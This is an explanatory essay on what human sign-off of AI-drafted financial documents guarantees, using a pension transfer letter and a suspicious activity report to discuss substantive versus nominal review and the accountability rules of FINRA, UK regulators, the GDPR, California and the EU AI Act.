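# Human Sign-off on Automated Financial Work and What It Guarantees

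## What it means for a human to be the decision-maker of record

Banks, insurers and financial advisers use AI systems to write letters, summarise client files and assemble reports, but they rarely let the software send the result by itself. An employee reads the draft, changes it if necessary and approves it, and the firm records that employee's name against the finished work.

Here, an *AI draft* is any letter, summary, report or assembled file that an AI system produces for a person to approve. *Sign-off* is the recorded approval that lets someone send, file or act on the draft. The *decision-maker of record* is the named person who, according to the firm's records, approved the work and who answers for it. "Decision-maker of record" is a descriptive term with no fixed legal meaning.

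The running examples are an adviser's letter recommending a pension transfer and a compliance officer's report of suspicious activity. Both are illustrations rather than any firm's documented procedure, and each contains a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss.

### An adviser's letter on a pension transfer

A defined benefit pension pays a set income for life, and often a smaller one to the member's surviving spouse. Many members can exchange that income for a cash sum, which moves into a personal pension that they invest at their own risk. They can rarely reverse the exchange. The adviser recommends for or against it in a letter that gives the reasons.

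Suppose the client is 58, and the scheme offers £320,000 in place of a pension of £14,000 a year from age 65. The firm's files hold the scheme's statement of benefits, a two-year-old questionnaire on the client's circumstances, a test of the client's attitude to risk, the charges of the new pension and the adviser's notes of three meetings. The adviser recorded in one line of the latest notes that the client got married in the spring.

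The AI system searches the client's files for the facts it needs and gives the adviser a one-page summary with a list of sources. By then it has already chosen which document to use for each fact. It took marital status from the questionnaire, which has a box for it, and passed over a conflicting line in the meeting notes, so the summary lists the client as single. The firm may keep a log of the files the system opened, but the adviser cannot spot the problem from that log, because the meeting notes will be listed there too.

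The system then projects what £320,000 might provide in retirement, compares that with £14,000 a year and writes eight fluent pages. The adviser sees a recommendation with its reasons. The system chose the growth rate, the age at which the projection stops, the alternatives to compare and the order of the arguments, or used defaults set by whoever configured it. Because a single client has no use for a spouse's pension, the letter gives that benefit no weight, which makes the transfer look better than it is. The firm stores the draft, perhaps with the instructions that produced it.

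At sign-off, the adviser can approve, edit or reject the letter. The letter is internally consistent, so even a close reading will not reveal the mistake. The adviser has to remember the wedding or go back to the notes. One adviser catches the mistake, corrects the letter and approves it. Another misses it, fixes a comma and approves the letter. In both cases, the approval entry shows a name, a time and a version number. Comparing the draft with the final letter would show which adviser caught the mistake, but if the draft had been sound, the comparison could not distinguish a careful adviser from a careless one.

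The letter then goes out under the adviser's name, and the client, who knows about the marriage, is the only person left who could notice.

### A compliance officer's report of suspicious activity

When a bank suspects that a customer's money comes from crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The report identifies the customer and explains the grounds for suspicion in a written narrative. A compliance officer decides whether to file it.

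Suppose monitoring software raises an alert on a small importer. Its account received 22 transfers in three weeks from individuals with no evident link to its trade, and nearly all the money went abroad within a day. An AI system collects the transactions, the bank's identity and ownership records for the company, and any earlier alerts on the account, then drafts the narrative. It looks back ninety days, its default setting. Eight months ago, the account of another company with the same owner showed the same pattern.

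The officer opens a case that contains a risk score, a timeline, a narrative and a recommendation to file, but does not mention the sister company. The officer also cannot see the alerts that the software closed or ranked too low for the queue, so the software has already made part of the decision about what to report before any person looks.

The officer can file the report, close the case or send it back for more work. Filing takes a minute, while sending it back takes an afternoon and delays other cases. If the officer files it, the bank keeps the case number, the decision, the officer's name and the narrative. Every statement in the narrative is true, but it leaves out one of the two companies, so the investigators who receive it learn of only one. The customer can't catch the omission because the bank isn't allowed to tell them about the report.

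### Substantive and nominal review

In a *substantive review*, the reviewer has the knowledge, time, information and authority to find an error and change the outcome, and uses them. In a *nominal review*, the reviewer signs off without doing the checking that other people assume was done. The adviser who went back to the notes gave the letter a substantive review. An adviser with forty letters due by Friday may not have time to do the same, even if they want to.

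The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding consultation document, says that reviewers need enough skill, power and incentive to step in if their oversight is to be more than box-ticking. Incentive is the useful addition, because the compliance officer had the skill to ask about related companies and the power to send the case back, but every practical pressure favoured filing.

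*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Well-written drafts probably make it worse, because readers can no longer spot careless work by its clumsy prose. The IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, writes in *It's Still Not Magic* (2026) that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time". Automation bias is one cause of nominal review among several. Even a sceptical reviewer has nothing to check a draft against without access to the source files.

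The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms look for signs such as rubber-stamping, where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. The pattern is worth checking but ambiguous, because good recommendations also lead to long runs of unchanged approvals.

Review also differs in how much of the output a person sees. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives approving a health insurance claim as an example. With a *human on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself and a person steps in periodically or in response to a trigger, such as a low confidence score. When intervention depends on that score, cases where the system is confident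 but wrong don't reach a person.

The pension letter has a human in the loop. The suspicious activity workflow has one only in part, because the officer approves every report but the software closes some alerts without human review. A bank could truthfully state that a person approves every report it files, yet its most serious failures might be among the alerts that never became reports.

The boundary between approving and observing is likely to move. *The Mills Review*, an independent review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), foresees a shift from occasional, human-led financial activity to services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". It describes five stages of the human role, which FindKnowDo's *FCA Review Charts AI's Reshaping of UK Retail Financial Services* lists as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The adviser in the example is an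 approver, whereas an observer would monitor a system that sent its own letters within set limits.

### Answering, checking and authorising

When a firm says that a human signs off on its AI drafts, people tend to assume that someone answers for the work, that someone has checked it for errors, and that someone with the authority to release it has done so. Any one of these can be true without the others.

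Answering for the work means that a client, a court or a regulator can find a responsible person or firm when something goes wrong. The FCA says its obligations stay with a business and its senior managers even when the business uses an AI agent, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported on 24 November. A year earlier, the regulator's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, had told Reuters, for *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), that it would apply its existing rules on senior managers and consumer protection. Opinion outside Britain is less settled. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, but only 18% of financial firms did. The firms' most common answer,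 at 35%, was that it depends on the case.

The decision-maker of record is responsible whether or not they found any errors. An adviser who approves the pension letter without reading it is as responsible for it as one who spent an hour on it.

Whether sign-off works as a check can be measured. Suppose an adviser reviews 100 draft letters, 10 of which contain a material error. The adviser finds the error in 6 of those 10 and makes needless changes to 9 of the 90 correct letters. The *detection rate*, the share of faulty drafts in which the reviewer finds the error, is 60%. The *false alarm rate*, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects, is 10%. The *override rate*, the share of all drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly, is 15%. If the corrections are sound and the needless changes do no harm, the *residual error* is the 4 faulty letters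 that reach clients.

Firms can easily count overrides, but the override rate is a poor guide to whether an adviser is catching errors. If 10 of 100 letters were faulty, an adviser who altered 15 at random would have an override rate of 15% but would, on average, have altered only one or two of the faulty ones.

Authority turns a text into an act of the firm. A pension letter, for example, becomes advice only when the adviser approves it. Approval is a formality unless the person can also refuse. A junior employee who can approve a letter but needs a manager's permission to reject it has half the authority that the record implies. The other two functions can belong to other people, since an assistant who prepares the file may catch the errors and a senior manager who has never opened it may have to answer for them.

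### Current use

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released ten agent templates for financial work that are built around this arrangement (*Anthropic Introduces Agents for Financial Services*, reprinted by Markets Media, 2026). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists five for research and client work, which build pitchbooks (bankers' presentations to prospective clients), prepare meeting briefs, review company earnings, build financial models and follow markets. The other five review valuations, reconcile the general ledger, close the month's accounts, audit financial statements and screen "know your customer" files, the identity and ownership records that banks keep on their customers.

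Each template combines written instructions for the task, connections to the data it needs and additional Claude models that handle parts of the job. It can run as a plugin alongside an analyst or by itself on Anthropic's platform, such as overnight or across a whole book of deals. Anthropic says that in both modes users review and approve the work before it is sent to a client, filed or acted on. Firms can adapt the approval steps to their own policies, so their strictness depends on the firm.

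None of the ten templates writes pension advice or suspicious activity reports. The screening template comes closest to the compliance example, since it assembles the file, reads the source documents and packages the difficult cases for compliance staff. FIS, which supplies technology to financial institutions, is working with Anthropic on an agent that comes closer still. FIS says this anti-money-laundering (AML) agent "compresses AML investigations from days to minutes". The time a person then spends on the result becomes a much larger share of the total, which makes it tempting to cut that time too.

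Anthropic provides an audit log where compliance staff can inspect every tool call and decision an agent makes on its platform. This is far more detail than most firms ever had about how a junior analyst put a file together. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include any mention of a similar log for the reviewer, such as a record of which sources the person opened before approving.

Information on named banks is harder to find, and the clearest recent example concerns trading rather than drafting. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story of 13 November, which reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Such a rule establishes who has authority, but not how well that person examines what the AI proposes.

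The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of the agent adopters were still in pilots. More than half of the firms (55%) worried about losing human oversight.

The latest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. The results appear in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the two regulators warned that the mix of firms had changed. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also described their agents:

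| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The categories overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent. Only 16% used agents for automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive steps such as making payments or approving customer outcomes. So people still make most of the decisions. The survey does not show how many firms have a person approve every output, because "decision support" covers both an adviser who reworks a draft line by line and one who forwards it. The 2024 edition is little help in identifying a trend because it counted uses of AI instead of firms. It found some automated decision-making in 55%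 of those uses, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

All these figures are self-reported. Participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asks readers to treat reported maturity as "perceived rather than objectively measured". The British answers point to a gap between policy and practice. DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms in the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Just 24% said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from suppliers, according to 凤凰网.

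A firm knows only about the errors that someone found, so more candid answers would not solve the problem. The adviser who caught 6 of the 10 faulty letters left 6 corrections in the firm's records. If the same adviser had caught only 3, the records would show 3, and the firm might conclude that its AI drafts were improving. To distinguish better drafts from weaker review, the firm has to know from some other source which drafts were wrong. One way is to plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the drafts and count how many the reviewer finds.

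## Rules that make a named person answerable

A signature on a financial letter identifies whom a client, regulator or court can question, and it is evidence that the signer adopted the contents. The firm usually remains liable, and the signature alone does not prove that the signer checked the work. Financial regulators add further duties. Some single out the person who approves a document, while others single out the manager who supervises the approvers.

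### Approval and review at US brokers

FINRA is the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a "retail communication" as a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA qualification, must approve the message before the firm uses it, and the firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the date of approval. The approval requirement has exceptions, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend nor promote anything.

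A newsletter for a thousand people needs a named approver, but a broker's letter to a single client counts as "correspondence", which no principal has to approve in advance, even if the client's retirement depends on it. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to have procedures for reviewing correspondence on certain subjects, such as complaints and instructions about clients' money, and lets them decide how much of the rest to review based on risk. A firm that does not read every letter before it goes out must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that they comply.

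Supplementary Material .07 to the same rule comes close to a legal definition of review. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue the reviewer found. The provision also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," so a log showing only that a principal clicked through four hundred emails would not satisfy FINRA. But the record doesn't have to show what the reviewer compared the message with, or for how long. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, a careful review and a careless one can leave the same complete record, consisting of a name, a message and a date.

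The rule also generally bars supervisors from supervising their own work, and the people they supervise may not set their pay. A principal can delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains "ultimately responsible" for it. Firms' files must show who prepared each outgoing letter and who reviewed it. For an AI draft, the preparer is presumably the broker who asked for it, although FINRA wrote the rule with human authors in mind.

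FINRA (2025) gave generative AI its own chapter for the first time in its oversight report for 2026. Member firms most commonly used it to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA suggests that firms consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model produced each output, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. It also warns about AI agents that act without human approval and about chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards, and suggests that firms consider "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight". The report creates no new requirements, so a firm that ignores these suggestions breaks no rule, provided its supervision is otherwise reasonable.

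Since then, FINRA has proposed loosening its one strict approval requirement. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, would let firms decide which retail communications a principal must approve in advance, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message and any history of problems. Part of the reason is AI, which can produce messages faster than principals can read them. Some commenters had also told FINRA that mandatory approval was "incongruous with extensive use of AI" to do the reviewing. Firms would remain fully responsible for what they send and would have to keep evidence that they had followed their own procedures. A firm might therefore need to show that its system works, rather than show a principal's name as it does now. Comments closed on 11 September, and any change needs the SEC's approval.

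### Suspicious activity reports

In the US, the duty to report suspicious activity falls on the institution. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, a bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects facts that may call for a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The bank appoints a compliance officer to run its anti-money-laundering programme, and in practice that officer, a deputy or a committee decides whether to file. Brokers have a similar duty, and FINRA requires senior management to approve a broker's programme in writing, but not each report. The form that goes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has a field for a contact office but not for the name of the officer who decided.

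Bank examiners take a similar approach. Their manual describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs them to focus on the bank's decision-making process. They are not supposed to criticise a bank for a missed report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. In the importer example, the AI system looked back only ninety days and missed the sister company. The officer who filed the incomplete report would probably face no penalty. Examiners would have better reason to ask who chose ninety days and whether anyone had tested that setting.

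The Act still allows civil penalties against an officer or employee who wilfully violates it. FinCEN used that power against Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram. Haider settled in 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. The case concerned long-running failures in the company's programme rather than a single mistaken judgement about one report.

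Under its general supervision rule, FINRA holds business managers responsible first. A 2022 notice quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022) describes a chief compliance officer's role as "advisory, not supervisory". FINRA will charge compliance chiefs with failing to supervise only if the firm gave them supervisory duties and they failed to carry out those duties reasonably, but this policy doesn't protect them from action by FinCEN.

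US law also affects which AI recommendations an officer has reason to question. It protects the bank and its staff from customer lawsuits over a suspicious activity report, so an officer risks little by filing a needless report but might be penalized for missing a necessary one. An officer thinking only about personal risk would approve recommendations to file with little scrutiny and examine recommendations to close a case. Yet the closed cases may have the least detailed records, because FinCEN told institutions in October 2025 that they do not have to document a decision not to file.

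British law puts more responsibility on one person. Firms appoint a nominated officer, who receives staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them to the authorities. An officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Because reasonable grounds are enough, an officer who did not read the file cannot simply plead that they suspected nothing.

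### Britain's Senior Managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for defined parts of a firm's business. According to the consultancy PA Consulting, the regime has always allowed delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, as long as the manager can show effective oversight. The adviser who signs the pension letter is normally not a senior manager. Advisers belong to a wider group whose fitness the firm itself must certify, and they must follow the FCA's conduct rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence.

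To penalise a senior manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility", the FCA must show that the firm broke a rule while that manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. In judging what was reasonable, the FCA considers, among other things, what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated to someone with enough skill and capacity, and how well they oversaw that person.

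A manager who gives each adviser forty AI-drafted letters a week has therefore made a decision that the FCA could examine. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleague in charge of IT or risk. In its view, each senior manager may have to show that they took reasonable steps with the AI tools in their own part of the business.

In Britain, the main question in 2026 was how much checking counts as reasonable. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused regulators of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability and assurance it expects (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. Aveni, which sells AI software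 to financial firms, complained that the FCA had confirmed that managers are responsible without explaining what that responsibility requires of them.

The FCA's Mills Review then concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound" (quoted by Slaughter and May). But according to Freshfields (2026), it also expected some regimes, including the Senior Managers regime, to come under growing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. This pressure is easy to see in the reasonable-steps test. A manager can oversee an adviser by asking questions, reading samples and watching for signs of overwork, but none of these methods transfers easily to an agent that acts continuously.

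The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes for new AI products, but creates no AI-specific rules. Its three main subjects are governance and accountability, the treatment of consumers, and operational resilience. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready, because it expects closer supervision. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

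On 24 November the FCA followed with expectations for agentic AI. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but responsibility stays with the firms, as Professional Adviser reported. A manager still has to work out, and be able to defend, how many letters one adviser can safely approve in a day.

### Who pays for a misstated fee

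Suppose instead that the pension letter understates the new pension's charge. The charge is 1.75% a year, but the draft says 0.75% because the AI system took the figure from an out-of-date brochure. The adviser signs, and the client transfers the £320,000. If the investments grow by 5% a year before charges, the client would expect about £428,000 at 65 but would have about £400,000.

The client's legal loss depends on what they would have done had they known the true price, so it is not automatically the missing £28,000. A client who would have chosen the same pension anyway has lost nothing through the misstatement. One who would have picked a cheaper pension charging 0.75% has lost about £28,000. One who would have stayed in the old scheme has lost a guaranteed income, which could be worth far more. The argument is likely to be about which of these the client would have chosen, and the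 firm's approval log can't settle that.

Under British law, responsibility would probably divide as follows:

| Who | Answers to | For what | Value of a record of careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The client | Compensation for breach of FCA rules, negligence or breach of contract | Supports the argument that the firm took reasonable steps |
| The adviser | The FCA, and occasionally the client | Failing to use due skill, care and diligence | Strong, if it shows that the adviser checked the fee |
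| The senior manager | The FCA | Failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach | Weak alone, because it covers only one letter |
| The AI supplier | The firm | Breach of its contract, often up to a cap | Helps rebut the reply that the firm should have caught the error |

The client would normally claim against the firm. The FCA's suitability rule requires a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that its advice suits the client. Another rule requires communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, but a client cannot sue for a breach of it if the firm took reasonable steps to comply. Under both rules, a record of real checking is part of the firm's legal defence. That record carries less weight with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles many such disputes without a court. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and may well decide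 that the firm should bear the cost of its own incorrect figure.

The record's contents matter more than its existence. If it shows that the adviser spent an hour on the letter but never opened the provider's current list of charges, it shows only that the adviser checked the wrong places. If it shows that the adviser opened the list, which gave 1.75%, and approved 0.75% anyway, it helps the client. The record protects the adviser best when the provider's own list was wrong, and the adviser checked the draft against it and recorded the check.

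Employed advisers can be made to pay clients personally, though this is rare. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal in England held an employed surveyor personally liable for a negligent house valuation he had signed. His employer was bankrupt and its insurance had lapsed, so there was no one else worth suing.

At a US broker, the equivalent letter would breach FINRA's ban on false or misleading statements, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Clients generally cannot sue for the breach of a FINRA rule itself. They usually bring claims in arbitration on grounds such as negligence, and use the rule as evidence of how a careful broker behaves.

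### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the adviser's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

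One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Much of the public account focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that control had shifted to the automated system over the years, but people still thought of the pilots as responsible.

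The parallel with the pension letter is close. The supplier built the search that chose the wrong brochure, and the firm decided how many letters an adviser should approve in a week. The adviser controlled only the last few minutes but signed off on the whole letter. Financial law, however, doesn't place the whole loss on the adviser. The firm usually pays the compensation, FINRA looks first to business managers, and the Senior Managers regime exists largely to move responsibility up the hierarchy. Elish's argument applies better inside the firm, where the adviser may lose a bonus, a job or a professional reputation over an error that the working arrangements made likely.

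Defenders of personal liability reply that someone needs a reason to check. If only the firm pays, an adviser with a deadline gains by approving quickly. An adviser whose career is at risk may open the list of charges, or refuse to sign forty letters by Friday, and the manager learns from that refusal that the workload is too high. This argument depends on the adviser being able to refuse. Otherwise, more liability frightens the adviser without getting more letters read. The argument is stronger for senior managers because they can change the workload.

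The best evidence that making a named person answerable improves their work comes from auditing. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), studied Britain's requirement that the lead audit partner sign the audit report in their own name. After it took effect, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, and auditors issued more qualified opinions, which record reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with partners doing more work. But the change coincided with the financial crisis, and comparisons with companies elsewhere can only partly correct for that. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?* (2019), found little sign of improvement when the US began to require audit firms to disclose the partner's name in a public filing. US partners did not have to sign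 the audit report themselves, and US audits may already have been under tighter control.

Evidence on the Senior Managers regime is weaker because it comes from firms describing their own conduct to their regulator. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved.

FINRA's figures are rare evidence of the errors that remain after a named person has approved the work. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff examined about 177,000 retail communications that firms had filed, each of which a principal was supposed to have approved first. FINRA found that 10% of those filed after first use broke its standards, as did 24% of those filed before use. These figures do not measure how many mistakes the principals had already removed, or what the rate would have been without their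 review. Principals at every firm had the same duty to approve, but their results varied widely. Firms in their first year of filing had a failure rate of 69% and accounted for roughly four-fifths of the failures among communications filed before use. They had to submit different material from established firms, which explains some of the gap. Inexperience probably explains much of the rest, and making principals answerable for the standards does not teach them what the standards are.

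An older experiment suggests that what people expect to answer for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. By contrast, an adviser whose manager asks every Friday how many letters went out is accountable mostly for speed.

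## Official tests of meaningful human review

An adviser can be answerable for a letter without having influenced its contents. The difference between responsibility and influence matters for several laws that protect people when a computer makes a decision about them but not when a person does. If any human approval counted as a human decision, a firm could avoid those laws by paying someone to click "approve" on everything. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to define how much the person must do.

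### The GDPR's rule against token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for an individual or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the individual, if a law authorises it, or if the individual explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the individual can give their side, contest the outcome and demand that a person step in.

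Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection authorities said firms cannot avoid it by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Firms should also record how far people take part in the decision, and at what stage.

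A loan officer who sees only a score and a recommendation would fail this test, however senior they are, because they don't have enough information. An officer who reads the whole file would still fail if they needed permission to depart from the recommendation, because they would lack authority. The guidelines set no minimum for how often reviewers must disagree with the recommendation.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that their role was little more than symbolic, and noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. In effect, the burden of proving that the review was meaningful fell on Uber rather than the drivers.

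### When a score is already the decision

A lender can have a capable officer with full authority and still let another company's software decide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data the applicant thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

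The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not be the decision-maker, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

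A bank employee's final approval therefore doesn't settle whether a person made the decision. But the judgment sets no threshold for when a bank "draws strongly" on a score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score is probably the decision. If it refuses 70, a national court would have to look at how the officers used the other information in the file.

The same reasoning might extend to some AI drafts. Suppose a supplier's system reads a disability claim and sends the insurer a written summary recommending refusal. If the claims handler nearly always follows the recommendation, the summary influences the decision much as SCHUFA's score did. However, the judgment concerned a calculated probability, so it is unclear whether a written summary would count.

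### British and Californian definitions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can issue regulations that do.

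Firms in Britain can now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three European exceptions. They must tell the individual about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive information, such as health data. If a lender's human review is only token, its decision can therefore be unlawful in the EU, whereas in Britain the lender usually owes the applicant these safeguards.

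The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation against the input data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A firm with a long run of approvals therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers assessed the output, though the approvals are not a breach by themselves.

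Where a firm places the reviewer also matters. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* lists approval before action, supervision during a workflow and review by exception among the options. With review by exception, a person sees only the cases that the system refers. If a lender's system refers 5 of every 100 applications, a person is involved in those 5, and the Act's safeguards would probably apply to significant decisions among the other 95.

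California's definition is the most concrete. The state's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making that businesses already using the technology must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they give people rights to notice, to information and, with exceptions, to opt out. A business stays outside them if its reviewer does three things:

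- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which was close to the SCHUFA test. The agency dropped that provision after businesses objected. As a result, the rules don't apply to a Californian lender whose loan officer analyses each file, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the score. In Germany, a court could conclude from the same pattern that the score was the decision.

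### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, which none of the privacy laws above mentions. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

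The duty on the builder is useful because a firm's staff can rarely fix a bad display. If a credit system shows only a score, even a well-trained officer can't see the payment history behind it. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker, because a builder could put a warning on every screen and an officer could read it, agree with it and still have no time to open the file.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses of AI that matter most in finance, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027.

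### Guidance from financial authorities

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board gave more detail on the reviewer's working conditions. It required reviewers to have ability, authority and incentive, and described effective oversight as having a "tangible positive impact", such as improving decisions or preventing harm. To create the incentive, it suggested performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. For example, an adviser's bonus might depend partly on catching errors in the pension letters, whereas a target of forty letters a week rewards speed even when errors are missed.

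The draft also told firms to assess whether their reviewers are effective. They should record when reviewers override the system, look for patterns and use the results to improve the system and the review. Firms should investigate reviewers who always approve, as well as those whose overrides suggest that the system is badly out of line with its purpose. Staff who did not design the system should monitor it after launch. When a firm buys a system, it should consider whether the product allows meaningful oversight. A drafting tool that shows the adviser a summary, but no easy way to compare it with the meeting notes, would do badly on that point.

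The final version of the practices, which remain voluntary, appeared on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions also expanded the material on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

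A trigger based on the system's low confidence would let through the letter to the newly married client. A firm could instead base the trigger on the kind of case, for example by requiring approval for every recommendation to give up a guaranteed pension.

The draft had also suggested adapting human resources controls to AI agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this idea and says firms should instead recognise that agents reason differently from people and may pursue their goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reported. The change affects how much a manager can rely on a good record. A trainee who has written forty sound letters has probably learned to ask whether a client's circumstances have changed. An AI system with the same record may not have handled a case where the client's questionnaire was out of date, so relaxing the checks at that point would be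 riskier with the system than with the trainee.

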